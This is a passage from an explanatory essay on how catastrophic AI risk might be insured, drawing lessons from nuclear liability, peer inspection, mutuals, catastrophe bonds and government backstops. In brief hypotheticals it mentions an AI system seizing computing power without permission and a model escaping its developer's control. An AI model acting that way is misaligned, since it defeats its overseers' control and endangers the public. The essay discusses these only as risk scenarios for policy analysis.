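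In a $57 billion accident, victims or taxpayers would bear about $40 billion. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, a fair premium to insure that $40 billion would be about $400,000 a year, or $4 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the true chance, so estimates of the subsidy vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, which is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

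Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the act has achieved its aims at negligible cost to the public. This is true of government spending, but it leaves out the risk that the public has carried without being paid for it. They also report that power companies and their suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry without a limit on liability, which, if true, means the limit is worth a good deal to them.

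The best defence of the cap is that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. Suppose a company with one reactor and $3 billion in assets causes $10 billion of damage. With unlimited liability and no shared fund, victims would get $3 billion plus whatever insurance the company had bought. Under the American scheme they would get the full $10 billion, because each reactor's owner would contribute $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this reasoning to argue for capping AI developers' liability at a level well above what they could pay themselves. Trout adds that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably not make a developer any more careful, though it might make the developer reduce its activity.

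This defence is weaker when the company at fault is rich. Google could pay far more than $16 billion, so a cap at the nuclear level would protect Google at its victims' expense. Lawmakers can also create a shared fund without a cap. Japan has held nuclear operators liable without limit since 1961, and its utilities still built more than 50 reactors. But an operator with unlimited liability may not have enough money to pay, and the operator of Fukushima needed government support to compensate its victims.

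### What changed after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance worked well. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurance pool was ready to pay their living expenses. Its adjusters advanced the money and asked families to return what they did not need, and some sent back several thousand dollars in total. The pool also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half the insurance available, so operators owed no retrospective premiums, which they have never had to pay.

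The arrangement had done less to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. The plant had liability insurance, and operators had known since 1975 that they might have to pay for one another's accidents. Yet they did not create an effective body to police themselves until after the accident, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A possible future bill was apparently too remote to change their behavior.

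The accident made the danger much harder to ignore. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid for claims and litigation. The operators had become "hostages of each other," according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1996 book is one of Trout's main sources. Regulators and the public turned against the whole industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

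Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to set standards and inspect plants. In 1980 they founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains that a mutual keeps its profits or returns them to policyholders. NEIL first covered the cost of buying electricity while a damaged reactor was out of service, and later covered damage and cleanup too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for damage at each site, and NEIL is the only company that sells it.

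Trout takes this history as a sign that mutuals prevent accidents better than insurers with outside shareholders, such as those in the liability pool. The theory is sound, since the owners of a mutual pay for one another's carelessness. But some utilities had owned a mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, since 1973, and this did not lead them to set up anything like INPO. The industry did that only in response to an accident, and NEIL then helped keep the new system in place.

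### How peer inspection gained force

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced people on loan from other operators. They watch crews at work, question managers and look at equipment, then write a confidential report. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5, where 1 is best.

Someone who runs a reactor is hard to mislead about how one should be run. Confidentiality also helps, because plant staff can admit a problem without it being reported in the press. But the public can't see how a nearby plant scored or whether its managers fixed the problems the team found.

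At a yearly meeting, INPO shows its plant ratings to the chief executives of the operating companies, because a confidential rating would be easy for a chief executive to ignore. The executive in charge of a poorly rated plant has to sit among people whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. Trout, following Rees, reports that INPO relies mostly on this peer pressure.

INPO's findings also affect operators' insurance. NEIL sells policies only to INPO members, and it uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and at what price. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL cover for damage and cleanup, and would struggle to meet the federal requirement to have such cover.

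In the most serious cases, INPO has needed the regulator. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its warnings to the owner's board and the commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs in 1988. The dismissals are evidence of INPO's considerable power, as Trout says, but INPO probably could not have removed the managers alone, because they had disregarded its private criticism until the government shut their plant.

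Shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had made the reactor. Trout recounts that as the trial began to reveal damaging facts about both companies, other plant owners pressured them to settle, and they abruptly did. The other owners were protecting the industry's reputation by keeping safety information from the public. Such concealment is less dangerous when a regulator has its own inspectors. The commission's staff can also read INPO's reports on a plant.

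### The record since 1979

No American commercial reactor has suffered a meltdown since Three Mile Island. A calculation from old insurance premiums suggests that this was not luck, though meltdowns are so rare that it could have been. Trout cites a 1981 study which found that the premiums implied serious core damage about once in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

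American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1981. At the accident rate implied by the premiums, they would have had about 11 serious accidents, but they had none. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty, so the real rate was probably lower. But even at a quarter of the implied rate, the chance of no serious accidents would be only about 6 percent. Either the insurers' estimate was much too high even for 1981, or the plants have become considerably safer since then.

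Reliability also improved. Reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and sudden automatic shutdowns became much rarer. Such shutdowns strain equipment and often follow a mistake, so their decline suggests better safety. High output is weaker evidence of safety, because a plant can keep running with a dangerous fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years of operation, and neither INPO nor the regulator had found it.

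Trout calls the industry "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation." That judgment is hard to test, mainly because every American operator joined INPO. Economists could compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with similar companies outside it, but they had no such comparison group for INPO. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after 1979, especially on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and operators gained decades of experience with the same machines.

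From the late 1990s, utilities also sold almost half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and a few large owners came to run many plants. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated these changes with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety had also improved after the sales. Some of the gains credited to INPO may therefore have come from better owners.

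The liability pool inspects plants itself and adds a surcharge for those it considers risky. Trout reports that the pool's ratings tend to agree with the commission's reports and with a safety index from INPO, which is some evidence that all three groups can recognize a badly run plant. It is harder to establish whether INPO's inspections made such plants safer than the regulator alone would have. Rees's detailed history makes it plausible that they did, and Peach Bottom shows how this could happen, though slowly.

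### How well the comparison fits AI

In 2024, Trout, then an independent researcher, argued that advanced AI seems to pose risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did when it was new. The 2025 paper, which Trout wrote after joining the AI insurance company AIUC, argues that AI developers are also hostages of each other and face the same temptation to skip precautions as the two companies in the earlier example.

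Trout adds that even well-meaning developers need a way to check one another. If ten of them independently assess whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. INPO's inspections address the same problem by exposing managers who are wrong about their own plant to people who disagree.

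The nuclear scheme depends on identifying the operators. There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear operators, which makes inspection easier but retrospective premiums harder. If six companies split the $4.5 billion from the earlier example equally, each would owe $750 million instead of $47 million. But identifying everyone who uses the models would be nearly impossible. CSIS objects that reactors stand in known places under one federal agency, while businesses have connected AI models to their work in millions of ways. It concludes that an AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would need new rules for when it pays and how developers and deployers divide losses. CSIS still prefers the act's layers to the US terrorism insurance program as a model for AI, because industry pays before the government does.

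AI developers probably share a reputation, but this is less certain than in nuclear power. Trout expects a rare AI disaster to provoke a public reaction against all developers, as Fukushima led to the shutdown of nearly all of Japan's reactors for several years. After a smaller accident, customers might switch to a competitor. American utilities in 1979 could share safety methods without helping a rival take their customers because most had regional monopolies, but AI developers compete for the same customers.

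A developer may also lose much less from an AI accident than a nuclear operator loses from a meltdown. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor, while a developer whose model helps someone make a biological weapon would still have its data centers and its model. This difference matters because the studies of Responsible Care suggested that companies regulate themselves best when they would also suffer from an accident.

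AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Most American reactors belong to two basic types and have run for decades, so an inspection every two years can find most of what matters. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that time. Insurers' prices reflect this difference. Trout reports that insurers might charge an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, at least 25 times the rate for a nuclear site. They may not offer much more cover as they gain experience. The nuclear pool's original limit of $60 million would be worth nearly $700 million today, so its current limit of $500 million is about a quarter lower in real terms after almost 70 years.

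Nuclear damage has physical limits, though Fukushima showed that they are very high. A pandemic engineered with AI could spread worldwide and cost far more than any fund could hold. Investigators can usually trace radiation to a plant, but they may never learn which model a terrorist used. Developers might also lose their customers and investors after an AI disaster, just as retrospective premiums came due, whereas utilities could keep selling electricity after Three Mile Island because their customers had no other supplier. An AI scheme would therefore have to collect more of its money in advance, perhaps through a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

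Nuclear operators hardly had to worry about foreign competition, because a utility in Ohio could not lose its customers to a reactor in China. But an accident abroad could still hurt them. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, operators around the world founded an association in 1989 to inspect one another's plants. AI developers face both problems. A costly American scheme could send some customers to Chinese models, including ones that anyone can download, and an accident with a Chinese model could still damage American companies' reputations.

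The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a license or close a plant, and Trout acknowledges that this power, together with the threat of stricter rules, helped make self-regulation work. The United States has no comparable licensing agency for AI, so the government had to use export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The president's promise never to stifle the technology also weakens any threat of stricter rules.

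Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of an AI version of INPO, but with a very long way to go. The Forum's members could start inspecting one another without a new law, as long as their lawyers kept prices and release dates out of the talks. They could also agree to show the results to every member's chief executive. But an executive who ignored a bad result could leave the Forum and keep selling the model, while the managers of Peach Bottom could not sell power because their plant had been closed.

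## Paying for losses too large for one insurer

An accident at one reactor leaves the others undamaged, so their owners can help pay for it. A fault in a widely used AI model, however, could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk. It undermines ordinary insurance, in which premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few.

### Why shared failures defeat ordinary insurance

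Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the customers' failures are independent, the yearly total typically differs from this by about $3 million. (The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 losses.)

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. Each customer's chance of a loss is still 1 percent, and the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other year.

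| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| Chance of losses above $20 million | Less than 0.2% | 1% |
| Worst plausible year | About $20 million | $1 billion |
| Effect of selling ten times as many policies | Losses become more predictable | The worst year costs $10 billion |

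An insurer with $20 million set aside for claims would almost always survive if failures were independent. But if the shared model failed, the insurer could pay customers only 2% of what it owed them.

Real policies fall between these extremes, because customers also make their own mistakes. An insurer can spread its customers across different models, but there are few to choose from. If its customers were split evenly among three models that fail independently, it would have about a 3 percent chance each year of losing at least $333 million. Reinsurance helps less than usual, since the reinsurer's other clients probably insure users of the same models.

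A single fault in ordinary software has already disrupted many businesses at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and other businesses. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. If insurers exclude such failures from their policies, their customers bear the losses.

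### What developers can pay on their own

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance cover, arranged through Aon, a small amount for a company of its size. *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (Semafor, 2025) notes that accounts of the amount differed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

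A developer can also set up a captive, an insurer that it owns. The developer pays premiums to the captive, which builds up a reserve and may buy reinsurance. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for online risks. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive but did not have one.

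A captive insurer forces the developer that owns it to save for accidents, but the money still comes from the developer. If a captive with $400 million in reserves faces a $1 billion claim, the developer has to cover the other $600 million. Because the developer pays for its own losses, it has as much reason to be careful as it would without insurance. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, no outsider with money at stake examines the developer's safeguards.

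Developers pass some losses to their customers by contract. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A hospital group that paid $600,000 in that period and lost $4 million to a faulty update would recover at most $600,000. The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers who are sued over it, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit.

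If a model helped someone black out a city, the residents could still sue the developer, because a contract binds only the people who sign it. Contractual liability caps therefore weaken a developer's incentive to protect its customers, but do little to reduce its liability for a catastrophe that harms the public.

In its share prospectus of October 26, 2026, Anthropic told investors that individual insurers, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also doubted whether insurers have the expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The company said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover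 a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's warning is therefore weak evidence of how much coverage insurers would offer, but it does show that the company is not counting on insurance to pay for a catastrophe.

Anthropic could cover substantial losses itself. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. It could probably survive a $10 billion judgment in a normal year. After a disaster that drove away customers and investors, it might be unable to pay both the victims and its suppliers.

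### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers as one possible way to cover disasters such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The developers would pay premiums and, like nuclear operators, promise to pay more if there is a large accident.

Shipowners have insured each other through mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs since 1855. A club covers its members' liability for oil spills, collisions, injured crew and damaged ports. Members pay at the start of the year, and the club can ask them for more if claims are higher than expected.

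The twelve clubs in the main international group insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and they share large claims. Under the terms for 2024, the shipowner's club paid the first $10 million of a claim and all twelve shared the next $90 million. Reinsurance that the clubs had bought jointly covered the amount above $100 million, up to about $3.1 billion for most kinds of claim. If a ship destroyed a bridge and caused $1.5 billion of damage, the reinsurance would pay $1.4 billion of it. Each club's share of the pooled $90 million depends partly on its past claims, so a club that accepts careless shipowners pays more over time.

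The clubs inspect ships and can turn shipowners away, and a tanker without such cover can't dock at most major oil terminals. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used this rule in 2012, when they cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. An AI mutual would have similar power only if cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with uninsured developers, or if a law required the cover.

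An insurer whose customers face related risks also has more reason to invest in safety than any one customer does. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An AI mutual could similarly pay for research into a safeguard that all its members needed.

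But a badly designed mutual would make its members less careful. Suppose one of six developers could spend $200 million on a precaution that prevents $600 million in expected losses. If the developer paid for its own accidents, it would take the precaution. If the mutual split every loss equally, the developer would save only $100 million and would probably skip the precaution. To counteract this, the mutual would have to make the developer at fault pay the first part of each loss, charge riskier members more, and make cover depend on inspections, as the nuclear mutual NEIL does.

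Copying the shipping clubs exactly would also leave some victims unpaid. A club normally reimburses a shipowner only after the shipowner has paid the victim, so its cover doesn't help the victim if the shipowner is bankrupt. International treaties solved this for oil spills by letting victims claim directly from the insurer, and an AI mutual should accept direct claims too.

### Catastrophe bonds

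A developer can use a catastrophe bond to raise money from outside investors. It sets up a separate company that issues the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets, and it pays the investors a yearly fee. If a disaster defined in the bond happens during the bond's term, the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back at the end of the term.

Suppose a $500 million bond has a 1 percent chance each year of a total loss, and the developer pays investors a 6 percent risk premium. The investors expect to lose $5 million a year and receive $30 million, plus interest on the safe assets. The developer pays six times the expected loss because nobody can be sure the chance is 1 percent. If it were 6 percent, the premium would only cover the investors' expected loss.

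The developer gets certainty in return. An insurer may be bankrupt after a disaster, but the bond's money is already there.

In January 2026, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposed bonds for the leading developers. It assumes they would pay 10 to 14 percent of a bond's value each year, made up of 2 percent for expected losses and 8 to 12 percent to compensate investors for the uncertainty. If five developers paid about $10 million each, their $50 million would support a bond of roughly $350 million to $500 million. AI Frontiers calls this a minimum and thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

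Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. A serious AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors could lose money on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests they could offset this by betting against technology shares, but that hedge costs money, so they would demand a higher payment.

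AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the terms.

#### What would trigger a payment

The bond contract has to define the disaster precisely, and every definition has drawbacks. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would be accurate, but victims could wait years. A bond that pays when the whole industry's AI losses pass a set total avoids arguments about which developer was at fault. It also weakens each developer's reason to be careful, because a competitor's accident can trigger the payout.

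The fastest option is to pay when someone measures a specified event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of computing power without permission. But the measurement may not match the damage. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the island's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen low enough in the areas the contract specified. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the bond paid in full.

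Biological disasters are harder to define than storms. The World Bank issued pandemic bonds in 2017, and an Ebola outbreak that began in Congo the next year killed more than 2,000 people. The bonds did not pay out, mainly because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A bond for outbreaks involving AI would also require proof that a model had made the outbreak possible, which would be a harder test.

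An AI developer usually holds the records that show what its model did, so an outside evaluator would have to confirm any event that triggers a payout. Hurricane bonds avoid this problem because neither side owns the weather stations. The contract would also need to cover events discovered after it expires, since a developer may take weeks to notice them, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. AI Frontiers suggests a compromise in which the money goes into a protected account when a measured event occurs, and a court later decides whether to release it.

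#### Whether bonds would encourage caution

Bond investors don't inspect AI developers' labs, and a fixed fee gives a developer no reward for becoming safer during the bond's term. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that each developer's fee rise and fall with an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, based on audits and safety tests.

Tying a developer's fee to its rating is sensible, but the amounts are too small to matter much. If a developer is responsible for $100 million of the bond and a better rating cuts its fee from 14 percent to 10 percent, it saves $4 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $4 million every half hour. A published rating might influence customers or regulators more than the fee influenced developers. Larger bonds would strengthen the incentive, but developers would have little reason to buy them voluntarily. A company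 gains nothing from insuring losses it could never pay, although the insurance would compensate its victims.

### Government backstops

Private insurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain and the United States after attacks that cost them far more than they expected. Both governments promised to help pay for the largest losses, but they charge for this in different ways.

Britain acted first, after the Provisional IRA bombed the financial district of London in 1992 and 1993. Insurers formed a mutual called Pool Re, which sells them reinsurance against terrorism. After a large attack, each insurer pays claims up to a set limit, and Pool Re pays the rest from its reserves and its own reinsurance. If this money runs out, the government lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the government in advance for this guarantee.

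The American program, created by the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, has no fund. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government shares the losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies. Under the 2019 version of the law, which runs through 2027, the government contributes only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest. For an insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in claims, the deductible would be $200 million. The insurer would also pay a fifth of the remaining $500 million, bringing its share to $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

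Insurers pay nothing in advance for the US federal backstop. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that unless total losses are extremely large, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money afterward through surcharges on commercial insurance. They argue that the deductible still gives insurers a reason to price the risk properly, and that the program makes improvised bailouts less likely.

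Terrorism insurance is now widely available, which is good evidence that a backstop can keep a market open. It is weaker evidence of how a backstop affects caution, because the owner of an office tower can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack. An AI developer decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it, so free protection would do more to weaken its incentive to be careful. The British method of charging in advance therefore seems a better model for AI, especially if careless developers paid more.

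The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* instead uses the nuclear scheme as its model and includes a method for setting the price. Under any model, a government would have to decide whom to protect. The terrorism programs support insurers with many customers, so they suit a fault that hits thousands of deployers at once. A developer that owes billions to the public needs a different arrangement, such as a mutual backed by a guarantee.

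#### Estimating a disaster before it happens

Under the American program, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues report that insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they have less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and that at least 90 percent respond.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to disable a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings affected. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injuries, then work out how much falls within their deductibles and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear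 power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. The scenario might be a faulty update that makes a popular model give wrong medical billing codes for three days. Every insurer would have to find out which of its customers used the model, estimate their claims, and subtract what its reinsurers would pay. The Treasury would then add up the insurers' estimates. Insurers that still provide silent coverage can't easily produce these estimates today, so the exercise would be worthwhile even if the total was rough.

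The terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so a similar program for AI could be cheap. Lloyd's of London also runs scenarios, but fewer firms take part: 57 underwriting firms in 2023, compared with more than 700 insurers in the American exercise in 2017.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to estimate than a single bombing. They expect underwriting to lead insurers to give less weight to the least plausible disasters. This seems too optimistic, because insurers need to know both the cost and the likelihood of an attack to set a premium, and the Treasury asks them only about the cost.

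### An example with all the layers

These sources of money could be stacked so that each starts to pay when the one below it runs out. Insurers call this a tower. The following hypothetical tower covers one developer's liability to the public. It assumes a mutual of six developers, each of which promises up to $500 million per accident.

| Who pays | Range of losses covered | $2 billion accident | $10 billion accident | $30 billion accident |
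|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer at fault, perhaps through a captive | First $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Commercial insurers | $0.5 to $0.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| The developers' mutual | $0.8 to $3.8 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond | $3.8 to $4.3 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
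| The government, which later recovers the money from developers | $4.3 to $20 billion | Nothing | $5.7 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Nobody, unless lawmakers act | Above $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $10.0 billion |

In the $10 billion accident, the developer at fault pays $1 billion right away, half of it through the mutual, and each of the other five pays $500 million. If the government recovered its $5.7 billion equally from the six over ten years, each would owe another $95 million a year. The government could instead charge the developer at fault more than the others.

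The bond in this tower is the one from the earlier example, which costs $30 million a year. If there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole government layer, a fair fee for that layer would be about $31 million a year, before any margin for uncertainty. The six developers could easily afford both the bond and the fee.

The lowest layers probably do the most to prevent accidents. The developer has $500 million of its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to avoid even moderate accidents, and the mutual gives five well-informed competitors a reason to check on it. The bond and the government guarantee mainly ensure that victims get paid.

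### Where such a tower could fail

The mutual's six members are too few to spread risk well. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of a major accident, the mutual would have about an 11 percent chance of facing at least one in its first year, before it had built up much in reserves. The members also use similar methods, so one jailbreak could work on several of their models at once. Cloud providers and chipmakers could join to add capital, but their businesses also depend on AI. The mutual should at least keep its reserves out of technology shares.

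A mutual also depends most on its richest members, who have the least need for it. Google can pay for most accidents itself and might see membership as subsidizing smaller rivals. The shipping clubs have less of this problem because no single shipowner dominates them. A law could make membership compulsory, or the mutual could set each member's payments according to its risk and let large companies choose a higher deductible.

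Members of the mutual would also be judging their competitors. If customers required the mutual's cover, members could keep a new company out of the market by refusing to insure it, much as the steel conduit makers used a safety code against plastic. They might also learn a rival's technical secrets from an inspection. Shipowners sit on their clubs' boards, but professional managers usually handle the claims. An AI mutual could go further by letting only independent staff see a member's records, giving other members only a rating, and allowing rejected applicants to appeal to an outsider. The mutual would still need antitrust advice. The European Commission examined the shipping clubs' agreements more than once, most recently in an investigation closed in 2012 without finding a violation.

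Developers may also expect a rescue whether or not a backstop exists. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, the US government approved $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines. A government that considers AI vital to its competition with China might be just as quick to save a leading developer. An agreed backstop could be better because lawmakers can set its price and conditions before a crisis, such as requiring that shareholders lose their investment before the public pays anything. But a company has reason to doubt that a future government would enforce such a condition against the only American developer with a particular capability.

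Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The insurance tower described above would pay for a fifth of the direct damage and none of the lost output. A backstop that kept insurance available after the disaster might therefore be worth more than the claims it paid.

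No arrangement of this kind would work for the worst disasters. After a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people, there might be no solvent insurer to pay claims and no functioning court to order payment. A developer's executives would also have little reason to fear liability for damages that nobody could collect.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become much worse. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $50 million of damage, and experts think the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in losses. A court could add the expected loss, $1 billion, to the award. The estimate would be very uncertain, and judges might be unwilling to rely on it. But California and New York generally don't allow companies to insure against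 punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself.

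## Judging whether insurance makes companies more careful

Some states bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, partly because of moral hazard: insured companies may take less care. Ordinary insurance has the same drawback. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" reply that insurers make up for it by demanding precautions, but this works only if those precautions prevent more harm than the reduced care causes.

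Suppose a company without insurance has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. It then buys insurance and grows careless, and the chance rises to 6 percent. If the insurer's inspections bring it down to 3 percent, the expected loss is $1.5 million and insurance has made the public safer. If they bring it down only to 5 percent, the inspections still prevent accidents, but the expected loss is $2.5 million, more than without insurance. Some of the best studies compare strict insurance with lax insurance, so they can't show whether either is better than none.

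### The debate among legal scholars

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers are often better than governments at collecting the information that safety rules depend on. An insurer has to estimate how often accidents happen, decide which precautions are worth their cost and check claims, and it loses money when it gets these things wrong. In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, they add that government regulators generally know no more than anyone else and aren't paid by results. They also point out that most home buyers can't judge how well a house would withstand wind or fire, but an insurer that covers thousands of houses can learn to. Car insurers have also funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

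Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for example, makes a policyholder more careful only because it leaves part of the loss uninsured. Competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer the factory a lower price the next year. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can reduce losses, as Trout notes, so the disagreement is mainly about how often insurers do this and in which industries.

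### Whether companies take too little care

Trout's December 2025 paper breaks the problem into two steps, starting with whether companies in an industry already take too little care for reasons an insurer could correct. If they take the right amount, insurance can only make them more careless.

Economists usually start with companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the damage they cause. A 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which Trout cites, found that about 6 percent of oil and gas producers in Texas left the market immediately after the state began requiring them to post bonds or buy similar protection. Most were small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply. The largest producers, which could already pay for their damage, hardly changed.

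Trout expected frontier developers to resemble the small oil producers but found that the biggest do not. Insurers might cover at most about $20 billion for one company, whereas Google's parent, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. In mid-2025, Trout thought a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt several start-ups, perhaps including Anthropic, which has since raised enough cash to pay it. Insurance would therefore add little to what the richest developers already stand to lose, although they could still be unable to pay for a much larger disaster.

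Racing seems to be the more serious problem. A developer whose chatbot invents answers loses customers, so it has good reason to fix the fault even without an insurer. But the risk of a rare accident that harms strangers doesn't reduce its sales until the accident happens. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. A small change in the wording of an opinion survey is weak evidence for that, but the economic argument doesn't depend on it.

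An accurate premium would not stop AI developers from racing each other, because it charges a developer for the same risk that liability already makes it bear. An insurer could do more by requiring the same safeguard from every competitor. It doesn't matter to the insurer which of its customers wins, so it has no reason to let one of them skip the safeguard.

Overconfidence makes racing worse, since the developer that most underestimates a danger is likely to be the first to build the dangerous system. Insurers have to think about rare disasters more systematically than developers do, under rules such as Europe's requirement that they hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But underwriters can be shortsighted too, especially if their employer rewards them for selling policies whose losses their successors will have to handle. Insurers may also be better placed than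 developers to protect the industry's shared reputation and to pay for research that benefits everyone, for the reasons given earlier for mutuals.

### Whether an insurer would do anything about it

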